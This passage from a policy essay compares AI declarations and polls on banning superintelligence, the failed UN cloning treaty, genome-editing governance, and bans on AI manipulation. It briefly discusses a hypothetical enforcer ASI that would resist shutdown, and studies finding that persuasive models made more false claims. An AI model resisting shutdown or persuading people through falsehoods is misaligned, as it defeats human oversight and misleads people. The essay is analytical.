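|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call | None | None | Principle | None | Principle | None |
| Christian and Jewish statement | None | None | Principle | Ban until conditions are met | Principle | None |
| Fraternity appeal | Principle | Ban | Ban | Ban until conditions are met | Principle | Ban |
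| Red Lines call | Example | Example | Example | None | Example | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | None | None | Ban until conditions are met | None | None |
| Pro-Human Declaration | Ban on AI control of them, not on AI help in building them | Principle | Ban | Ban until conditions are met | Ban on some forms | Ban |

None of the declarations specifically bans using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, although hardly anyone would defend doing so. This is probably because treaties already forbid biological and chemical weapons, whatever tools people use to make them. A missing ban is therefore weak evidence of disagreement. Signatories may also leave out a subject because they think it belongs in another document. In July 2026, for example, the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that produced a separate declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Religion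 Watch's *On/File* (2026).

The bans also differ in how easily an inspector could apply them. The Fraternity appeal would outlaw "uncontrollable systems", so somebody would have to decide what counts as uncontrollable. The Pro-Human Declaration rules out AI designed to replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down. An inspector could test for at least some of these features.

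A clearly worded ban can still forbid too much. The Fraternity appeal says that AI must never make life-or-death decisions, including in healthcare. Taken literally, that would stop a hospital from letting an AI system choose which patient gets a donated liver, even if its choices saved more lives. Many people who oppose autonomous weapons might want to allow this use of AI.

Superintelligence is the only item that four of the six texts would ban, and all four would ban it temporarily. A temporary ban is easier to agree on, because someone who thinks superintelligence would be an idol and someone who hopes it will cure diseases can both sign. They would disagree once the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. The first might then want a permanent ban, which the statement does not support.

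The declarations also pose a problem for using a machine to enforce the prohibition list. The night watchman described earlier is a superintelligence, so all four texts would forbid building it for now. It would also keep improving itself and resist unauthorised attempts to shut it down, and the Pro-Human Declaration rules out both. The Fraternity appeal says AI must be "a tool, not an authority", which would exclude a night watchman even if scientists thought it safe. An enforcer run by humans would avoid most of these objections.

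### Polls on banning superintelligence

Polls, unlike petitions, include people who would refuse to sign. In autumn 2025, FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. The results suggest real support in both countries, but the questions were different, and the American figure combines support for temporary and permanent bans.

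The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely US voters in February 2026, asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. It reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight. This is good evidence that voters like the principle of oversight but much weaker evidence that they support a ban, since a person can want oversight of a technology without wanting to prohibit it.

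Campaigners for stricter rules commissioned all three polls, and neither country is representative of the rest of the world. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey covered 25 countries but asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, not about a ban. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Given differences this large, American support for banning superintelligence does not justify assuming that most people in Asia would support a ban.

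### What a signature is worth

The signatories of these declarations selected themselves. Someone who thinks humanity has a duty to create superintelligence would not sign, and no organiser counts refusals. Religious signatories cannot commit their faiths, and neither could those who signed the 1993 declaration. Richardson notes that there is no single official Sikh statement on AI and that Buddhist traditions differ, with some Eastern ones welcoming robot monks. Religions for Peace, a worldwide interfaith organisation, admits that uniform guidelines are "elusive" because concerns vary with local values and traditions.

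Broad wording also commits a signatory to very little. The organisers of the Red Lines call point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO have adopted a prohibition on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But the prohibition is in a non-binding recommendation, and China, which runs one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, adopted it too. The states' agreement did not settle what counts as mass surveillance or give anyone the power to stop it.

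A commitment is better evidence when it is hard to keep. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of American citizens, which led to a public dispute. A group of Catholic ethicists filed a legal brief supporting the company's position on weapons. Their support suggests that a secular company and religious thinkers can defend the same limit for different reasons. But the dispute shows that a ban on machines deciding to kill could meet resistance from a powerful government.

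People who sincerely support a ban may not support enforcing it. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would probably require inspectors in data centres and penalties for countries that refused to admit them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions neither, so the number of signatures does not measure support for them. The signatories of the Fraternity appeal asked for an institution with enforcement powers but did not say whether it could use force against a state.

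Like these declarations, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding when it was adopted. It gave later campaigners a standard to appeal to, and governments turned much of it into two binding treaties. That history is a good reason not to dismiss the AI declarations as empty. They have already given people who disagree about religion and politics a common demand, which diplomats could use as a starting point.

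The comparison is less encouraging about speed, because the two human rights treaties came into force only in 1976, 28 years after the Universal Declaration. Many governments still violate them. Governments also voted for the Universal Declaration, while most signatories of the AI declarations speak for themselves or for private organisations. Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of Religions for Peace, says his own movement has "not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action".

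## The attempt to ban human cloning and heritable genome editing worldwide

People can sign a declaration without giving anything up, but governments negotiating a treaty have to decide what to outlaw at home. Between 2001 and 2005, nearly every government that spoke on the subject at the United Nations wanted to ban the cloning of babies, but the talks ended without a treaty.

To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell. This produces an embryo with almost the same DNA as the animal that supplied the body cell. Scottish researchers made Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. In reproductive cloning, doctors would place a cloned human embryo in a womb to grow into a child. In research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a laboratory for a few days and then destroy it to obtain stem cells, which they hope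 to use against disease.

### A narrow ban and a total ban

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty against reproductive cloning only. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 27th meeting* (2001), the German delegate, Christian Much, said that a narrow subject would "win a speedy consensus" and deter irresponsible researchers. More than 40 states had already joined the initiative. UN News' *Measures on terrorism, human cloning passed by General Assembly* (2001) reports that the Assembly approved the plan without a vote that December.

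The agreement was nearly complete, but Grenada's delegate proposed a committee "on" reproductive cloning instead of "against" it, so that the committee could fairly consider the argument that a ban would drive research underground. He withdrew the proposal when he found little support.

The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church and attends the UN as an observer, raised a more serious objection. Archbishop Renato Martino rejected reproductive cloning, but he thought research cloning was an even worse offence against human dignity because scientists would create human beings in order to destroy them. France and Germany wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, which he considered the lesser wrong.

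Much had some sympathy with this. In an interview reported in C-Fam's *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*, he said he was just as worried about research cloning. He called the narrow ban a "tactical consideration" because a debate over a total ban might take years, and somebody might clone a baby in the meantime. C-Fam campaigns against abortion and research cloning, but the remark is believable because German law prohibited both kinds of cloning.

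By October 2002 the United States, Spain, Costa Rica and other states were backing a rival proposal for a treaty to ban all cloning that produces a human embryo. According to the United Nations summary of that month's debate, the American delegate argued that a ban on cloned babies would be hard to enforce if laboratories could freely make cloned embryos, and that creating embryos to destroy them in experiments was as wrong as cloning a child. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that the proposed treaty would have been stricter than American law. The House of Representatives had voted for a total ban, but the Senate had not.

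Supporters of the total ban gave different reasons. Ethiopia's delegate said human life begins at conception. Nigeria and Portugal worried that researchers would exploit women in poor countries as a source of eggs or embryos. Kenya's delegate compared letting each state decide on cloning to letting each state decide on human rights, according to the United Nations' *Ethical Issues Stressed as Legal Committee Continues Debate on Two Draft Texts* (2004). These states had something like an overlapping consensus among themselves, since a secular feminist could accept the argument about exploitation without believing that an embryo is a person.

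Their opponents also had moral reasons. South Korea's delegate said research cloning could bring hope to hundreds of millions of patients with conditions such as diabetes and spinal cord injury. Singapore's delegate said that nobody had a monopoly on the truth and objected to states that wanted to impose their values on others. Both countries were permissive about research cloning but restricted reproductive cloning.

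### How the states voted

Neither plan came to a vote in 2003. In November, Iran asked the Assembly's legal committee to postpone debate for two years, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC), an association of 57 mainly Muslim countries. Iran said the OIC was not taking sides and wanted time to find a consensus. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions.

Most leading supporters of the narrow ban voted for delay, and most supporters of the total ban voted against it. The OIC itself was divided. Uganda, a member that also sponsored the total ban, spoke against the motion. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year. Aschwanden reports in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that the United States and Costa Rica had hoped to force a vote on their treaty but apparently decided they would lose.

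When the debate resumed in October 2004, Belgium offered a compromise. Its proposed treaty would ban reproductive cloning without exception and require each state to ban research cloning, suspend it or regulate it strictly. China dropped its objection to including any rules on research cloning, which it called an important concession. Britain's delegate said his country would neither help negotiate a total ban nor sign one, according to the United Nations (2004). The next day the American delegate called a partial ban unacceptable.

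That November the delegates gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a non-binding declaration proposed by Italy. The General Assembly adopted the UN Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The table groups some states by how they voted, using the roll calls in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

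| States | Position on research cloning | 2003 motion to delay | 2005 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Belgium, China, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Each state should decide | For | Against |
| United States, Costa Rica, Italy, Ethiopia, Kenya, Philippines | Ban it everywhere | Against | For |
| Iran, Turkey, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan | Wait for a consensus | For | Abstained |
| Germany | Ban it everywhere, but only by consensus | For | For |
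| Norway | Banned at home | Against | Against |

Countries' votes on the declaration did not always reflect their moral views. Norway voted against it; its delegate opposed both kinds of cloning but saw no merit in a non-binding declaration. Canada prohibited both kinds and also voted against. Sudan's delegate opposed both but did not want to push that view on others, so Sudan did not take a restrictive position on research cloning. Spain argued for the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration in 2005, after an election had replaced a conservative government with a Socialist one. The election is a more likely explanation for the reversal than a change in Spanish moral traditions.

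The declaration calls on governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments disagreed about whether this covers research cloning. The American delegate took it as a call to ban all human cloning. Russia's delegate supported the text but hoped states would leave room for research cloning, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). South Africa abstained and said research cloning was consistent with the text because its purpose was to protect life. Britain and China voted against the declaration because others might read it as a total ban, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*.

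By then, countries struggled to agree on wording even for the judgement they shared. Belgium proposed that the preamble quote an earlier UNESCO text describing reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. The committee accepted this by only 59 votes to 47, with 41 abstentions. Presumably none of the 47 supported reproductive cloning, but many probably feared that naming it alone would imply that research cloning was acceptable.

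### Why a shared ban produced no treaty

The talks ended without a treaty because the ban that nearly everyone wanted became tied to a contested one. Britain wanted a narrow treaty with only the first ban, while the United States wanted a total treaty with both. Each preferred no treaty to the one the other wanted.

Some states that wanted a total ban would have accepted a treaty banning only reproductive cloning. Liechtenstein's delegate argued in 2002 that this narrower treaty would discourage unethical behaviour in every country without encouraging it anywhere, since each state could still ban research cloning at home. The narrower treaty would probably have succeeded if the United States had agreed to it.

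The United States replied that a treaty distinguishing between the two kinds of cloning would in effect authorise scientists to create embryos in order to destroy them. The other worry, about enforcement, has some force, because a laboratory that has cloned embryos has already done most of the work needed to produce a cloned baby. But a total ban would not have kept such embryos out of laboratories in Britain, China or South Korea if those countries had refused to join. Belgium made roughly this point when it said that a treaty needed to include the states with the scientific capacity to clone.

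Opponents of research cloning probably also had a bargaining motive, since they would have had little left to offer in exchange for the unpopular ban once the popular one had passed. Much warned in 2002 against mixing "consensual and non-consensual issues" and said an all-or-nothing approach would benefit only irresponsible researchers and obscure sects. Singapore's delegate later complained that a group of states had "paralysed the process" in this way.

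Supporters of the narrow ban could have made a treaty among themselves, but they wanted one that every state would join, because a scientist who faced a ban in one country could move to another. A treaty without the United States and dozens of other countries would have left scientists many countries where they could still do the work.

Considered alone, a ban on reproductive cloning passes Gaus's test, because almost every government preferred it to no rule. It failed as part of a treaty because governments also cared about what the treaty left out. A worldwide list of prohibitions could fail for the same reason, since governments would care about its omissions too, each of which would favour the permissive side.

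### What governments did agree on

UNESCO's member states condemned reproductive cloning in 1997, in Article 11 of the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. The UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration the following year. The text was easier to accept because it was not binding and did not settle the status of embryos. It mentions changes to the human germline (eggs, sperm and embryos) only as potentially contrary to human dignity, and leaves the matter for UNESCO's bioethics committee to study.

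The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further by opening the Oviedo Convention for signature in 1997. Doughty Street Chambers' *Cloning human rights human dignity and international governance* calls it the first binding treaty devoted to biomedicine. Article 13 prohibits any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants, and Article 18 prohibits creating human embryos for research.

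Britain and Germany never signed, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain, which allowed scientists to create embryos for research, thought the convention too strict. Germans objected that it gave too little protection to embryos and to people who cannot consent to research. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in drafting it and could have signed, but none did.

A 1998 protocol to the convention bans the creation of a human being genetically identical to another. Its drafters let each state define "human being", which avoided the dispute that later defeated the UN treaty. The Netherlands declared that it took the phrase to mean only a person who has been born, which leaves research cloning legal. Even so, *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reports that only 23 of the Council's 47 members had ratified the protocol.

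UNESCO tried again in 2008, when its working group recommended a treaty against reproductive cloning. The group decided in 2009 that more dialogue would be enough, then again recommended a binding instrument in 2010. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011 and returned to it in 2014, without practical results. Langlois, who attended some of the meetings, recalls that one expert asked why Germany and Brazil considered a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought it timely in 2001.

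By 2008 scientists had learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. This made research cloning less important to medicine, but the old dispute over it still discouraged governments. The outgoing chair of the expert committee thought governments would never reach a consensus on a ban, because the underlying question was the status of the embryo. Agreement on reproductive cloning had also weakened. Some of the experts no longer accepted the argument that a clone would suffer from living in the shadow of the person who supplied the DNA.

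No birth of a cloned human has been confirmed since the UN talks failed. National laws are part of the reason, and so is the low success rate of cloning in animals. Langlois reports that supporters and opponents of cloning mostly agreed that attempting it in humans would be unethical for the time being, because of the danger to mother and child.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change. Editing a sick person's blood or liver cells, by contrast, changes only that patient's DNA. Heritable editing became practical after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place.

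Governments again appear to agree. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had relevant laws, guidelines or other policy documents. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 70 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and another five prohibited it with possible exceptions. The other 31 had unclear policies or none. No country explicitly permitted it.

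As with cloning, countries agreed widely about births but much less about research. Eleven countries permitted editing embryos that would stay in the laboratory, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), six had unclear policies and 56 had no policy. A diplomat seeking a treaty on heritable editing would have to stop other governments from tying it to laboratory research.

The Center for Genetics and Society, some of whose staff helped write the survey, argues that the count shows a global agreement is achievable. That is a little optimistic, because a prohibition may be a criminal law or only a guideline that officials can change. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, a smaller survey of 39 countries, found 25 with bans in legislation and four, including China and India, with bans in guidelines. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) also note in *Response to Levrier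 re* that the larger survey classified existing texts and did not consider how legislatures or courts might revise them.

China's weak rules became a problem in November 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to make the girls resistant to it by altering the CCR5 gene. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father from passing on the virus. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

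The condemnation did not mean support for a permanent ban. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of a summit held in Hong Kong that month, who said the risks were too great to permit clinical trials "at this time", but that scientists should now define a responsible path towards them. In 2019 Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other prominent scientists called for a moratorium on edited babies but supported laboratory research on embryos. An earlier review, *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, had also found that most published statements opposed heritable editing "at the current time".

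In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represent researchers and companies in the field, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They argued mainly that nobody could yet make it safe. Their members also have a commercial reason to distance treatments for existing patients from a practice that alarms the public, though this does not make their safety argument wrong.

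### Embryo-editing companies in 2026

Investors have continued to fund companies that want to edit embryos. Phoenix Technology (2026), a Chinese news service relaying a *Financial Times* report, says that two American start-ups closed within a year without announcing a scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and the founders of Manhattan Genomics fell out over where to operate.

A third company, Preventive in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening, is funding academic research on germline editing and hopes to commercialise the technique eventually. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started another embryo-editing company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. *This startup wants to prove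 gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin's aim as proving that the potential benefits of repairing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

The companies developing heritable genome editing say they want to prevent inherited disease, though some supporters also hope to influence traits such as intelligence. Two of the companies have closed, one for lack of funds and the other because of a dispute between its founders, so their closures are little evidence of whether the technology will work. If a surviving company produces convincing evidence of safety, governments will have to decide whether to allow heritable editing that appears safe, a question most of them have been able to postpone.

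*Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, a 2026 review, describes global governance of human genome editing as fragmented and largely voluntary. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a governance framework in 2021 and planned to assess how countries were applying it after three years. The 2026 review found that no such assessment had appeared by the end of 2025.

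### Objections that better safety would answer, and those it would not

Present techniques can cut DNA in the wrong place or change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A mistake could harm the child and pass to later generations. People who oppose heritable editing only for this reason should change their minds if it becomes safe enough. Proving that it is safe will be difficult, because animal studies can reveal only some of the risks and the effects on a person's grandchildren would take decades to observe. Advanced AI might shorten the wait if it could reliably predict the effects of an edit.

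Many people also object that hardly anyone needs heritable genome editing. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. This objection is strong when screening can already prevent the disease, but it fails for the few couples who cannot produce an unaffected embryo.

Inequality is a different kind of worry, because greater safety could make it worse. If editing became safe, many rich parents might buy it to make their children healthier or more intelligent. Governments could respond by paying for everyone's treatment, at least for disease. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* lists fairness, social justice and non-discrimination among the WHO's principles. It also reports that the WHO committee recognised an entitlement to live without a genetic disease for which there is a cure. A supporter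 of editing could appeal to that entitlement once editing counted as a cure, so the WHO's principles do not all support a ban.

Objections based on dignity would remain even if the techniques were safe. In the UN debate on cloning, Cameroon's delegate feared that a child might become like a product from an assembly line. Critics could make the same complaint about parents who choose their children's genes, even if every child is healthy. Safety also would not satisfy a Catholic who believes that researchers must not destroy embryos while perfecting the technique.

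The charge of "playing God" can mean that only God may decide what humans are like, or that people should not take control of something they understand poorly. Better knowledge would help answer only the second concern. Believers disagree about the first, since many think God wants people to heal the sick.

Principled objections can fade too, though usually for other reasons. Many people condemned in vitro fertilisation when the first baby conceived through it was born in 1978. It is now routine in most countries, although the Catholic Church still rejects it. Familiarity and seeing healthy children probably changed opinion more than any new argument about dignity.

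The present near-consensus against heritable editing includes people who want a permanent ban and people who want to wait. *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that if scientists show the procedure is safe and effective, countries with strong principled objections will keep their bans while others start to license it for serious diseases. Britain has already legalised a related technique, mitochondrial donation, which replaces a small part of the DNA that mothers pass on, but it has not legalised edits to the main genome.

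A survey of current laws cannot show how many countries would drop their bans if editing became safe, because these laws seldom distinguish permanent reasons from temporary ones. Drafters of a global list would have to ask each government whether it would still support the ban in that case. If many said no, there would be an overlapping consensus on a moratorium but not on a permanent ban. Making the ban permanent while everyone still agreed would let its firmest supporters veto any later change, so governments that only wanted to wait would have good reason to refuse.

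## A ban on AI manipulation of beliefs and values

The legitimacy of every other global prohibition partly depends on a ban on AI manipulation. If AI systems could change what people value, whoever controlled those systems could win consent to any ban, or to its removal. A government asked whether it still supported a ban on heritable genome editing, for example, could no longer assume that its citizens' views were their own.

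The night-watchman proposal forbids extortion in negotiations but contains no general ban on manipulation. It would let countries form a world government as long as nobody coerced them, so a state could use AI to make its neighbours want such a government without coercing anyone. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* imagined a superintelligence under American or Chinese control that set out to disrupt the other country's culture. The commenter thought the night watchman could prevent this, but worried that legitimate influence would be hard to define and that a slightly wrong definition might itself cause lock-in.

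### How well AI persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models told to argue for a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

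Tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people fear AI will do, added only 0.43 points on average in these experiments, where the models were given personal information such as participants' politics and their reasons for their views. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked much better, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

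However, the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. An AI fact-checker rated 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when the model was told to use facts, and 78% when it was given other instructions. The fact-checker's ratings agreed closely with those of professionals. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

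*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

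Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. But most of the change in opinion faded. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

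The experiments measured changes in paid participants' opinions about British policy, so they are weak evidence that AI could change someone's religion or deepest values. But they did not test a system that people talk to every day for years, which might have a larger and more lasting effect. Even a short-lived effect could matter if a government ran its campaign in the week before a referendum on a list of bans.

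### Four definitions and three cases

Philosophers disagree about how manipulation differs from persuasion. On one view, manipulation bypasses reason. The legal scholar Théo Antunes similarly describes persuasion as an attempt to "convince through logical reasoning" in PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery: the manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers faulty. Other writers define it as exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or fear. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) emphasises that the influence is hidden from the person being influenced.

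The table applies these definitions to three imaginary cases. An advertisement shows a beautiful couple and a bottle of perfume. A missionary's chatbot names the church that runs it and offers comfort and religious teaching to people who have lost a relative. A state's patriotic AI tutor teaches history to ten-year-olds at school and selects the episodes most likely to make them proud of their country.

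| Manipulation is... | Perfume advertisement | Missionary's chatbot | Patriotic tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Yes, because the picture gives no reason to buy | Partly, because it offers arguments as well as comfort | Mostly, because children learn loyalty before they can assess the case for it |
| Trickery | Not if the advertiser expects viewers to know it is a fantasy | Not if the missionary believes the teaching | Only if officials know that the selection misleads |
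| Exploiting weakness | Perhaps, if it plays on insecurity | Yes, if grief counts as a weakness | Yes, because children tend to trust their teachers |
| Covert influence | No, because viewers recognise an advertisement | No, because it names the church | Yes, if pupils think the selection is neutral |

Defining manipulation as bypassing reason would include hymns, national anthems and most advertising, but exclude the most effective method in the experiments, which was to supply a great many facts. The trickery definition depends on what the manipulator sincerely believes, so a fanatic could teach falsehoods without manipulating anyone if he believed them. With a chatbot, it is also unclear whose sincerity matters, since it could be the developer's, the church's or the AI system's.

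Whether someone exploits a weakness depends partly on whether the message does the listener good. An atheist may think a missionary's chatbot exploits the bereaved, while the missionary thinks grief is when people most need to hear the truth. Defining manipulation as covert influence avoids this dispute, but permits a massive campaign of persuasion as long as the campaigner is open about it.

### The EU's ban

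The prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act have applied since February 2025, and they combine several of these ideas. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice only if it meets every one of these conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum sets out in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
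- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision those people would not otherwise have made.
- The changed behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

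Article 5(1)(b) has the same conditions, except that the system must exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, rather than use a particular technique. Examples include an AI toy that urges children to attempt increasingly risky challenges and a system that targets older people with scams.

The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). Under the guidelines, a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone. The ban on subliminal techniques covers influence on people's values and opinions as well as on their decisions. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which is transparent,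 respects informed consent and complies with other laws. They also treat personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The perfume advertisement would therefore be legal. EU law already bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, but this advertisement is not subliminal because viewers can plainly see the attractive couple.

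The missionary's chatbot would probably be legal too, unless it led people to do something like give away their savings. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm, and a change of religion is none of these. Bereavement is also not one of the vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b), although Article 5(1)(a) can cover vulnerabilities that 5(1)(b) leaves out.

Someone could argue that the patriotic tutor exploits its pupils' age, but they would have to prove significant harm, and the government would deny that patriotism harms children. A government might also invoke the Act's national security exception, which applies to these bans, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

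The harm requirement makes Article 5 easier for people with different worldviews to accept, since nearly everyone opposes scams and self-harm. But it also means a system could change millions of people's values without breaking the rule. Developers can also test manipulative techniques in the laboratory, because the Act exempts research before a product's release.

### China's rules on AI companions

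China's *Interim Measures* on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes them in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers may not encourage emotional dependency, design services to control users' psychology, or use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests. They may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and, after every two hours of use, remind them how long they have been using the service.

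A liberal could support all of this. But the article that bans emotional manipulation also forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or conducts "illegal religious activities". *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (Economic Information Daily, 2026) lists safeguarding national security among the rules' stated aims. A missionary's chatbot that befriended users could be illegal in China because of its message, even if its methods were honest. The rules exclude educational services that involve no continuing emotional interaction, so they would probably not apply to the patriotic tutor.

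The EU and China have both banned harmful AI manipulation, but this is weak evidence of an overlapping consensus. They agree about fraud and protecting children, but they differ on religion and politics. There, the Chinese rules protect official values from persuasion, while European human rights law protects people who want to persuade others to reject official values.

### Freedom of thought in international law

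Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may restrict how people practise a religion, for example to protect public safety or the rights of others, but never what people believe. Article 18(2) prohibits "coercion which would impair his freedom to have or to adopt a religion". This clearly covers threats and punishments, but probably not persuasion by a tireless AI system, even if it works better than a threat.

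The Universal Declaration had recognised a right to change one's religion, but several Muslim-majority states objected to repeating that in a treaty, so the covenant's drafters compromised on a freedom "to have or to adopt" one. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not joined.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology (devices that record or alter nervous system activity). They urged governments to protect freedom of thought and mental privacy, and to insist on explicit consent. They also advised against using the technology on children except as treatment, and called for stricter rules on products that could influence behaviour or encourage addiction. UNESCO recommendations are not binding, but this one is evidence that governments with very different official worldviews can agree to protect the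 brain itself.

### Two Greek cases about religious conversion

The leading precedent on how far one person may go in changing another's beliefs is the European Court of Human Rights' *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993). By 1986 Greek police had arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, more than 60 times. That year he and his wife visited the wife of an Orthodox church singer in Crete and talked with her about religion for perhaps fifteen minutes, until her husband had them arrested. Greek courts convicted Kokkinakis under a law from the dictatorship of the 1930s. It prohibited attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs by inducements, by fraud or by "taking advantage of his inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety".

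The European Court ruled for Kokkinakis by six votes to three. The judges held that religious freedom includes, in principle, the right to try to convince one's neighbour, because the freedom to change religion would otherwise mean little. But they distinguished this from improper proselytism, such as offering material advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in need, violence and brainwashing. They took these examples from a 1956 report for the World Council of Churches. The Greek courts had repeated the words of the law without explaining what Kokkinakis had done wrong.

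Judge Pettiti agreed with the result but wanted to condemn the law itself. He thought it dangerous to let a state assess a person's weakness in order to punish someone for talking to them. Judge Valticos, who dissented, thought religious freedom did not include persistent attempts to change other people's religion. Two other dissenters, in an opinion reproduced on Lexploria, argued that genuine teaching is open and avoids false pretexts. Some of the evidence supported them. The woman testified that she would not have let the couple in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses, though she also testified that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

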